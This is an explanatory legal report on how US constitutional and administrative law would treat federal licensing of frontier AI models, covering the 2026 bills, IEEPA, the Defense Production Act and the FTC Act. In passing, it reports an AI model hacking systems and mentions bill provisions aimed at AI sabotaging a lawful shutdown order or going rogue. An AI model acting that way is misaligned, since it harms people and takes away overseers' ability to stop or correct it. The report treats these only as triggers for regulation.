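# Federal Licensing of AI Development under US Constitutional and Administrative Law

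## AI licensing proposals and how they would work

A license is permission from the government to do something that the law otherwise forbids. Federal law requires such permission before anyone sells a new prescription drug or runs a nuclear reactor. Congress has never required it for artificial intelligence models, although the executive branch has used older statutes to similar effect. Several bills before Congress at the end of 2026 would require a license for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Drafters usually define these by the computing power or money used to train them.

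None of the bills has become law, so no court has ruled on a federal AI licensing statute. Judges would have to work from the law on other kinds of licenses. A licensing regime forbids an activity until the government approves it. Congress sets the basic duty, and an agency fills in the safety standards. Officials then grant or refuse approval, often based on facts from auditors or inspectors. They may also have power to shut down a model in an emergency or fine a company that disobeys. Different constitutional rules govern each of these steps, so judges would review them separately and could strike down one while leaving the others in force.

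### What makes a rule a license

A manufacturer must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. Sales stay illegal while the agency deliberates, so under a license requirement like this one, an agency can keep a product off the market by not deciding. A company can usually sell a dietary supplement, such as a vitamin pill, without the FDA's approval, and if the agency believes the supplement is unsafe, the government bears the burden of proving it.

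The other common tools of regulation leave the company free to act. A reporting duty requires it to tell the government what it is doing or what has gone wrong. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). In an audit, an outside examiner reports on the company but normally has no power to stop it. Under liability rules, the company decides for itself what to do and pays damages if someone is hurt.

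Some arrangements resemble licensing but do not require government approval. Companies planning a large merger must notify the federal antitrust agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. After that, they may close the deal unless the government goes to court and stops them. A power to block a product works in a similar way, because the activity is lawful until an official acts against it. The difference from a license matters a good deal in court, even if it can look small to the company. An official who blocks a product must give a reason and evidence, while an official who has not yet approved one may have produced nothing that a judge can examine.

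The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies make rules and decisions and how courts review them, defines a license broadly, as any agency "permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption or other form of permission". The FRONTIER Act's registration requirement may well fit that definition. It would bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless the developer had paid a fee and had a current disclosure statement on file. The statement would list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. It would not cover the model's safety, and no official would have to find the model acceptable. Because nobody would have discretion to refuse registration, the requirement isn't the kind of licensing regime that worries constitutional lawyers.

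### From statute to agency to court

Licensing decisions are the last of three steps. Congress first passes a statute that forbids an activity and names an agency to administer the law. The agency then makes rules, which the APA defines as statements with future effect that carry out law or policy. For most binding rules, the agency must publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its final choice. Finally, the agency makes decisions about particular parties. The APA calls the outcome of such a decision an order and expressly includes licensing in this category. A regulation that sets the computing threshold for frontier models is therefore a rule, while a letter refusing to approve one company's new model is an order. That company has a much stronger claim to a hearing than the public has when an agency writes a rule for everyone.

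The FRONTIER Act would require federal licenses for private auditors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), but not for AI models. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the licensing rules through the APA's notice-and-comment procedure. The Under Secretary would then grant or refuse individual licenses under those rules, and a rejected applicant could sue.

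In court, the applicant could make two kinds of argument. It could accept the statute but challenge the agency's decision, by showing that the official misread the law, skipped a required step or gave no adequate reason. If that succeeds, the court usually sends the matter back to the agency, which may correct the error and reach the same result. Or the applicant could argue that the Constitution forbids what Congress has authorized. If that succeeds, the ruling also binds Congress, and the agency cannot fix the problem by improving its procedure or reasoning.

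Constitutional challenges can also be either facial or as-applied. In a facial challenge, a company asks the court to hold a provision invalid in all its applications. In an as-applied challenge, it argues only that the government cannot lawfully apply the provision to it on the facts of its case. Facial challenges are hard to win. Under *United States v. Salerno* (1987), a Supreme Court case about pretrial detention, the challenger must generally show that "no set of circumstances exists under which the Act would be valid". For laws that restrict speech, the Court is more generous and will strike down a law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. This test is still hard to meet. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court sent two challenges to state social-media laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not examined the full range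 of activities the laws covered.

A developer that sued on the day a licensing act became law would have to address every model the act covers, including models whose danger nobody disputes. A developer that waits until it is refused a license has a concrete record and a more sympathetic case, but its victory may help no one else. A company can, however, object to the agency's structure early, because whether an official holds office lawfully does not depend on the facts of any one model.

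Courts apply one of three levels of scrutiny to a law, depending on the right at stake. They apply rational basis review to ordinary economic regulation and uphold a law if any legitimate purpose could plausibly support it. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld an Oklahoma law that stopped opticians from fitting lenses without a prescription from an eye doctor or optometrist, while conceding that the law might impose "a needless, wasteful requirement in many cases". Intermediate scrutiny applies, for example, to laws that burden speech regardless of its content, and requires the government to show an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest. Strict scrutiny applies to most laws that single out speech for its content, and requires the government to prove that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would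 serve it.

A licensing law could require every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power to pass a government safety test. Computing power is a crude proxy for danger, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. That crudeness hardly matters under rational basis review, but it could lead a court to strike down the requirement under strict scrutiny. Whether courts see a model as an industrial product or a form of expression may therefore decide the outcome before they hear any evidence about the test itself.

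Courts normally sever, or remove, an invalid provision and leave the rest of the statute in force if the rest can still operate and Congress would have wanted it to. Judging each part of an AI licensing scheme separately is therefore more useful than judging the scheme as a whole.

### From model acts to the 2026 bills

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, issued a framework for AI legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office proposed that an independent oversight body license sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licenses would depend on risk management, testing before deployment and incident reporting.

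The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a model licensing act in 2024 and a second the following spring. The second, *Model Legislation* (2025), based permits on independent private audits and added hardware monitoring, liability reform, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. Nearly all of these provisions reappear in at least one of the 2026 bills. Hawley and Blumenthal returned in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the bill would prohibit deploying an advanced model in interstate or foreign commerce until the model met the bill's safety criteria.

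In July 2026, after a hack by an OpenAI model, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government restrict or shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, provided the text of the bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight*, 2026).

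By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The most far-reaching proposal came later that month. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). An emergency stop also drew Republican support in October, when Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to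 battle over AI regulation*).

Members of Congress released two more proposals just before the end of the session. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release that Targeted News Service carried.

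### The bills compared

The MONITOR Act, the SAFE draft and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The superintelligence bill would instead use permits from the new department (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

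| Bill | Who it covers | What needs approval | Who decides | By what standard | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers of advanced AI models | Release of a model | New Commerce Department regulator, relying on IVOs for assessments | The regulator's evaluation regime | In the Senate since December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier developers | Government evaluators test before internal or external deployment; the Secretary can block release | Secretary of Commerce, with the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government-set safety standards; unacceptable danger | Discussion draft |
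| FRONTIER Act, July text (Obernolte, Trahan) | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with extra duties for larger companies | No model; large developers must register, and auditors need a license | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; the Secretary for emergency orders | For audits, whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; for emergency orders, imminent catastrophic risk | H.R. 9925, in House committees |
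| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Developers of advanced AI models | No general approval before release; the government can block dangerous models | New Commerce Department regulator, relying on IVOs | No binding federal safety standards | Revised text, without Obernolte as formal sponsor |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu) | Companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems whose training compute cost over $100 million | Nothing in advance | Secretary of Homeland Security, through the cybersecurity agency CISA | Whether a listed incident has occurred | H.R. 9917, in the House |
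| Ban Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar, Ocasio-Cortez) | Laboratories working on "advanced" AI | Work on advanced AI; superintelligence is banned outright | Secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The Secretary defines "advanced", with an adjustable threshold | H.R. 10538, in the House |

Only the MONITOR Act and the Ban Superintelligence Act are plainly licensing regimes, and they regulate different activities. The MONITOR Act, Schiff's bill, controls release. Hashim and colleagues describe it as putting the Trump administration's present practice into statute. The Ban Superintelligence Act covers the research itself, so a laboratory would need a permit even for advanced work it never intended to publish or sell. A release is much easier to describe as speech than a training run in a data center. A developer refused permission to release has also already spent the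 money on development.

The SAFE draft is harder to classify, and whether a company must wait for government evaluators matters more than the label. If it must hold back a finished model until they report, slow evaluators can block release as effectively as a refusal, and the scheme is a license in substance. If it may release the model after giving them a fair chance to test it, the Secretary has to act to stop the release. The draft would also let CAISI make developers "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would be a standing condition on how a company conducts research, whatever happens to any particular model.

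Coverage depends on numerical thresholds, which have some odd results. The July text of the FRONTIER Act applies from 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only a "large" developer must register, meaning one that over the past 36 months had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The duty to hire a licensed auditor begins at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Because both conditions must hold, a laboratory that had raised and spent $20 billion without yet selling anything would have to report incidents but would not have to register or hire a licensed auditor. The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers only companies that offer their system to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it, so a developer that keeps all its models in-house is not covered.

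The proposals give officials very different amounts of freedom to adjust these lines. Under the July FRONTIER text, the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them. Lieu's bill requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year, in either direction, after weighing listed factors such as the burden on small business. According to Wilkins, the superintelligence bill would give the Secretary of Artificial Intelligence complete authority to define "advanced" AI. Wider discretion makes it easier for the law to keep up with the technology, but also exposes the law more to the charge that Congress has given away its legislative power.

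The safety standards vary as much. Under the FRONTIER Act, auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate "to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If an auditor compared expected values, a model worth $100 billion to the economy would pass even with a one-in-ten chance of causing $500 billion in damage, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. The sponsors almost certainly did not intend that result, and an auditor might well reject such a mechanical reading. But the wording permits it and gives no method for comparing lives with revenue. Lieu's bill uses a more factual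 standard. It lets the government act once a listed incident has occurred, such as an AI system's sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people.

Small drafting errors can matter too. The July FRONTIER text defines a frontier developer by reference to "subsection (l)" of its definitions, but that section has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). The intended reference is easy to work out, because l is the twelfth letter and the twelfth paragraph defines a frontier model. A court would very probably read it that way, but a company facing a penalty of $1 million a day would still raise the error.

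LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the original FRONTIER Act is before the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce their texts in a Congress under Democratic control, probably with changes. The treatment of state law has already changed. The July FRONTIER text would bar states from imposing their own obligations on developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, but none of the three December texts would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest weakness.

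### Amodei's outline and the case against licensing

Developers have also proposed legislation. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than under current law.

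Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation the following month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, but he opposed a general pause. Legally, this wait looks more like merger control than drug approval, because the company waits for a fixed time and the government must act if it objects. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain.

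Free-market organizations such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, oppose licensing itself. An argument George Stigler made in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) supports their position. He argued that established industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. The cost of an application does not shrink in proportion to the applicant's size, so it burdens small newcomers most. High thresholds answer part of this objection, since none of the bills with published thresholds would burden a small start-up. They do less for companies just above the threshold, which are the most likely to challenge the leaders.

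The other long-standing complaint about licensing is that it causes delay. Officials can expect blame if they approve a dangerous product, while the people a delayed product would have helped seldom learn of it, so officials have a career incentive to be cautious. Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 drug law found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market fell by more than half after Congress tightened the approval process. Later comparisons with Britain attributed only part of the fall to the statute. Delay is a greater concern for AI in one respect, because a model can be out of date within months. Meanwhile, a foreign developer may publish the weights of a comparable model without applying for a US license.

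Whether liability could do the job instead is the real crux, and here the best guide is Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Shavell identified four considerations. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risk, and it saves administrative cost because the courts become involved only after harm. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims would probably never manage to sue. Frontier AI pulls hard in both directions. Developers understand their models far better than any agency does. But no company could pay for an engineered pandemic, and a company that cannot pay has too little reason to prevent one. For harms of that size the argument for some check before release seems to me-

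rit more weight; for ordinary harms, liability may well be enough.

A court applying rational basis review would not weigh these arguments, because Congress may choose a clumsy remedy. The arguments matter under higher levels of scrutiny, where the government has to explain why a less restrictive measure, such as audits or liability, would not work, and the policy literature becomes evidence.

### The legal question behind each part

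Without a licensing statute, the executive branch must find authority to license AI in older laws, and the major questions doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic or political significance. A new statute would largely remove that problem, but it would have to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its lawmaking power to someone else. It must therefore give the agency an intelligible principle to follow. A statute that gives a Secretary complete authority to define "advanced" AI would test that limit more severely than one that only lets an Under Secretary raise a numerical threshold.

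Requiring approval before release, as in the MONITOR Act, raises the question of whether a model or its weights are speech under the First Amendment. If they are, the requirement may be a prior restraint, which is a government order or license requirement that stops speech before it happens. Courts distrust prior restraints more than punishment afterwards. Refusing approval raises the issue of procedural due process, the Fifth Amendment right to notice and a fair hearing when the federal government takes away liberty or property. An emergency order also raises the question of how long the government may wait before holding that hearing.

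The choice of decision-maker raises its own constitutional questions. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The Constitution allows this for inferior officers but not for principal ones, so the appointment's validity depends on how closely the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary. Using private auditors also raises the question of how much public power Congress may give to private parties.

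Inspection powers must satisfy the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches, and a duty to reveal trade secrets may amount to a taking of property. The House bills handle fines differently. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security impose up to $20 million a day after an agency hearing, while the FRONTIER Act would require the Attorney General to go to court to collect fines. Agency-imposed fines carry much more legal risk since *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury.

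The July FRONTIER text would bar most court challenges to a provisional emergency order until the Secretary issues a final one. It would exempt claims that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. That exception does not settle how far Congress may postpone a judge's review of a shutdown while the model stays offline and the company loses customers.

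## Licensing AI under existing statutes

None of these bills has passed, so a president who wanted to license frontier models today would have to find the power in the Constitution or in an older statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal research group, already describes the Trump administration's control over new models as "de facto licensing". The administration built that control largely on export-control law. In *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI reviewed the other statutes a president might use and concluded that they could not support a comprehensive licensing system. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise concluded that approval rules for AI models would need new legislation. Some of the older statutes could still support parts of a licensing system.

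### What a president can do alone

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, hours before steelworkers were due to begin a nationwide strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against the president six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes, one of them the Defense Production Act, allowed the government to take property in some circumstances, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

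Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurrence than on Black's opinion. Jackson sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president who acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress has the most power, which includes the president's own authority plus everything Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome may depend on events as much as on legal theory. A president who acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress has the least power and can win only if the Constitution gives the power to the president alone. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had provided other ways to deal with such a dispute.

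If a president, citing no statute, barred companies from training models above 10^26 operations without the Commerce Department's approval, the order would fall into Jackson's twilight zone at best. The failure of licensing bills would not prove that Congress had refused the power, since most bills die for reasons unrelated to their merits. But the president would still need a constitutional power to rely on, and the most obvious ones, commanding the armed forces and conducting diplomacy, have little to do with domestic AI training. Jackson also rejected the idea that commanding the military makes the president commander of the country's industry. In practice, the government would have to show that a statute authorizes the order, which would place it in Jackson's first category.

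### Who decides what a statute means

For forty years agencies had an advantage in disputes of this kind, because *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984) required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that the APA requires judges to decide questions of law for themselves. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, especially if the agency has held it consistently and it draws on expertise.

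An official who wanted to treat access to a chatbot as a "service" or a "transaction" under an old statute would therefore have to convince a judge that this is the best reading. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give agencies discretion in new legislation, either by expressly authorizing them to define a term or fill in details, or by using flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks that the agency has stayed within the limits of that grant and reasoned sensibly, but does not substitute a different policy.

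### How the major questions doctrine works

After *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to the government's reading of an ambiguous statute over a challenger's. When the stakes are very high, the major questions doctrine goes further and puts the government at a disadvantage.

A court first asks whether the case is extraordinary enough for the major questions doctrine to apply. The main sign is that the agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance. Judges also look at whether the agency has used the statute this way before, whether the subject lies within its usual expertise, and whether Congress has debated the same policy and declined to adopt it. There is no fixed threshold, though Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that a rule requiring billions of dollars in private spending is enough. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023),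 by two former officials of the Federal Communications Commission, argues that the Court's standards are so vague that nobody can know whether an AI regulator's important actions would survive judicial review.

If the doctrine applies, a plausible reading of broad words is not clear authorization, so a court may reject the agency's claim even if the dictionary definitions of those words could cover it.

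The Supreme Court's decisions during and after the pandemic show how much difference this makes. *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) concerned a ban on many evictions, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had issued under a 1944 law that let it make rules "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease. The agency's argument had some basis, since evicted tenants do move in with other people and spread infection. But the next sentence of the law listed measures such as fumigation and pest extermination, and the Court thought the agency's reading set no limit on its power. It asked whether the agency could also order free grocery deliveries to the sick. The Court put the ban's economic impact at nearly $50 billion.

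In *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), the Supreme Court blocked a workplace safety rule that told large employers to require COVID-19 vaccination or regular testing for 84 million workers. The agency's statute concerned "safe and healthful working conditions", and the Court reasoned that the virus was a danger of everyday life, present at home and at sports events as well as at work. It accepted that the agency could regulate particular workplaces with special risks, such as laboratories that handle the virus.

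*West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) was the first majority opinion to use the doctrine's name. The Environmental Protection Agency could set limits for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and had traditionally used this authority to make individual plants run more cleanly. It then proposed to shift electricity generation across the country from coal to gas and renewables. Congress had considered similar programs several times without passing them, so the Court doubted that Congress had already authorized one in a little-used section of an old law.

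The last of the four, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), involved a statute that let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" rules on student aid during a national emergency. The Secretary invoked this power to cancel about $430 billion of debt. The majority held that "modify" suggests modest change and that the Secretary had in effect written a new program.

An AI licensing rule based on an old statute would very probably trigger the major questions doctrine. The rule would determine whether some of the country's largest companies could sell their main product, no agency has ever run such a system for software, and Congress is debating whether to create one. The doctrine would apply less clearly to an order covering one model for a few weeks.

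### The tariff decision

The most recent major test, and the most useful for AI, was the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had declared national emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that presidents mostly use for sanctions. The tariffs were at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. IEEPA authorizes the president to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property during an emergency. Small businesses and twelve states argued that these words did not cover tariffs.

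On February 20 the Court agreed with them by six votes to three. The part of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion that all six joined uses fairly conventional reasoning. IEEPA lists many powers, including the power to block, void and prohibit transactions, but not the power to impose tariffs. The government could not name any statute in which the power to "regulate" included the power to tax. Reading the word that way would also make part of IEEPA unconstitutional, because the same phrase covers exports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

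Only two other justices, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, joined the sections of Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, considered the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary statutory interpretation led to the same result. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. As Gorsuch noted, the dissenters included justices who had joined earlier major questions decisions. The doctrine therefore remains good law under those earlier majority decisions, but Roberts's discussion of it in this case does not bind lower courts.

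The justices who accept the doctrine also disagree about what it is. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Roberts Court Rejects Trump's Tariffs* (2026) counted four opinions that embraced it in different ways. Gorsuch thinks it protects Congress's lawmaking power and requires the president to identify clear statutory authority. Barrett sees it as part of ordinary interpretation, in which a sensible reader considers how much power is at stake. In an AI case, Barrett's approach might more readily allow context to make up for a word missing from the statute. In *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) expected the fractured decision to affect delegated executive power well beyond trade but considered the doctrine's future unsettled.

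### IEEPA and the exemption for information

IEEPA is a better basis for licenses than it was for tariffs. It lets the president act "by means of instructions, licenses, or otherwise", so it expressly mentions licenses, while the statute's failure to mention tariffs was at issue in *Learning Resources*. The Treasury Department has run licensing programs under the statute for decades. When it imposes sanctions, it typically forbids a class of transactions and then licenses exceptions. The Court also declined to define the outer limits of the power to regulate imports, so its decision leaves these programs in place.

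Under IEEPA, however, the president must declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, and may then control only transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. An American laboratory that trains a model in an American data center for American customers does not obviously meet either condition. The government could point to the company's foreign shareholders or to foreign spies who want to steal the weights. But if a small foreign shareholding were enough, the president could license nearly any large American business. A court would probably treat that as the sort of claim the Supreme Court rejected in *Alabama Association of Realtors*.

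IEEPA might support a narrower scheme. The Institute for Law & AI suggested that the government could require foreign companies to follow safety measures before selling AI services in the United States, or require American laboratories to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. The Biden administration used the statute in a similar but milder way in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report transactions that could let those customers train powerful models for malicious hacking.

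Even a narrow scheme would run into the Berman Amendment, an exemption that Congress added in 1988 and broadened in 1994. It bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and news feeds, in any format. The amendment does not protect some materials that fall under other export controls. A separate exemption covers personal communications that don't transfer anything of value.

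Two federal district courts applied the exemption to software in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to use IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The government argued that it was only regulating business dealings such as app-store distribution and hosting. Both courts blocked restrictions because they would have stopped users from exchanging videos across borders. Congress later passed a statute that named TikTok and its owner, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

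A chatbot's answers look much like informational materials, since they are mostly text that passes from one country to another. Model weights are harder to classify because, although they are literally information, nobody reads them and their main use is to run a machine. In June 2026, after the government used export-control rules to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, one challenger argued in its complaint that Fable was protected informational material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considered IEEPA as a substitute legal basis for those restrictions and found it "even shakier" than the export rules, partly because of the Berman Amendment. The most relevant existing emergency declaration, on information technology, was also a poor fit because the administration that issued it was concerned with imports from foreign adversaries.

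### The Defense Production Act

*The Defense Production Act of 1950*, the other obvious candidate, has no special exemption for information. It gives the president power over domestic industry, and Congress has widened its definition of national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. Under Title I, which contains the act's main powers, the president may require companies to accept government contracts and perform them before other work, and may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defense.

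These words could, on a generous reading, support a license. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the government could take control of the supply of advanced chips and allocate them only to companies that met federal safety requirements, or order companies that did not to put other work ahead of frontier development. Laboratories need chips to train frontier models, so the effect would be close to a licensing regime for training. The institute called this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the statute and thought it unlikely.

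Using Title I of the Defense Production Act to license AI would face at least three legal obstacles. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes one of them: before managing a civilian market, the president must find that the material is "scarce and critical" and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without significant disruption to civilian supply. Advanced chips might qualify. A finished model probably would not, since a company can copy software at almost no cost.

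Past use of the Defense Production Act's allocation power is another obstacle to licensing AI under it. During the Korean War, the government rationed metals such as copper and aluminum so that the military would have enough. Later presidents have made little use of the power, apart from allocating medical supplies during the pandemic. A licensing scheme would use it to stop companies from producing something, even though the military might not need the chips. The argument that the Act covers production and not restriction is too broad as a general rule, because all rationing restricts somebody, but it is much stronger against a safety license, since restriction would be the license's whole purpose.

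The major questions doctrine may also limit the use of the Defense Production Act to license AI. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) examined the Act after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Anthropic's Claude model on the Pentagon's terms. He accepted that Congress had clearly authorized some compulsion, but argued that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products. Forbidding a company to train or sell a model would be even further from the Act's ordinary use than forcing it to supply one.

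President Biden made a milder use of the Act in October 2023, when Executive Order 14110 required developers of large models to report their training activities, their protection of model weights and the results of safety tests. The initial threshold for most models was 10^26 operations, the same as in the July FRONTIER text. The order relied on section 705, which lets the president collect information needed to administer the Act. The Commerce Department began requiring reports by late January 2024, and President Trump revoked the order a year later, before any court had ruled on its legality.

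Opinions differed on whether the reporting requirement was lawful. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, argued that the statute did not authorize parts of the order. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum called the public arguments against the requirement legally dubious but acknowledged that the requirement was unusual. The department had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of defense industries, including one of the AI sector in 1994, whereas the order called for continuing reports. The reporting rule is in any case weak precedent for licensing, because section 705 does not let officials refuse permission.

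Most of the Act may also expire soon. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* shows that Congress extended those provisions only until its stopgap spending law ends, on December 11, 2026 at the latest. A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the Act until 2031 but would let the government prioritize contracts only in declared national, natural-disaster or public-health emergencies. The bill mentions artificial intelligence only as a subject for a new subcommittee to consider studying.

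Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, on voluntary agreements, would remain in force if most of the Act lapsed, because it is one of a few sections with no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It lets the government approve an agreement among competing companies and give them a defense against antitrust claims. AI laboratories could use it to agree on common safety tests or a slower pace of training. Such an agreement might achieve much of what a license would, as long as every important developer chose to join.

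### The FTC Act and government contracts

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Congress has specified that a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the harm. A company's release of a model it knew to be dangerous might well meet this test, and the FTC can bring a case before anyone is harmed if harm is likely.

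The FTC has built something like a regulatory system from such cases. It sued many companies over poor data security, and most settled by agreeing to security programs and outside audits. In several settlements it also made companies delete models they had developed with illegally collected data. The Institute for Law & AI thought the FTC could use the same approach to impose safety practices on AI laboratories one case at a time.

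Such settlements bind only the company that signs, and a company can refuse to sign. LabMD, a medical testing company, refused and won in a federal appeals court in 2018. The court threw out an FTC order to overhaul the company's data security because the order's standard of reasonableness was too vague to enforce. A more basic problem is that the FTC would have to prove that a particular release was unfair. A license shifts that burden to developers. This would be a large change under a 1914 statute, and a court would want to see where Congress had approved it.

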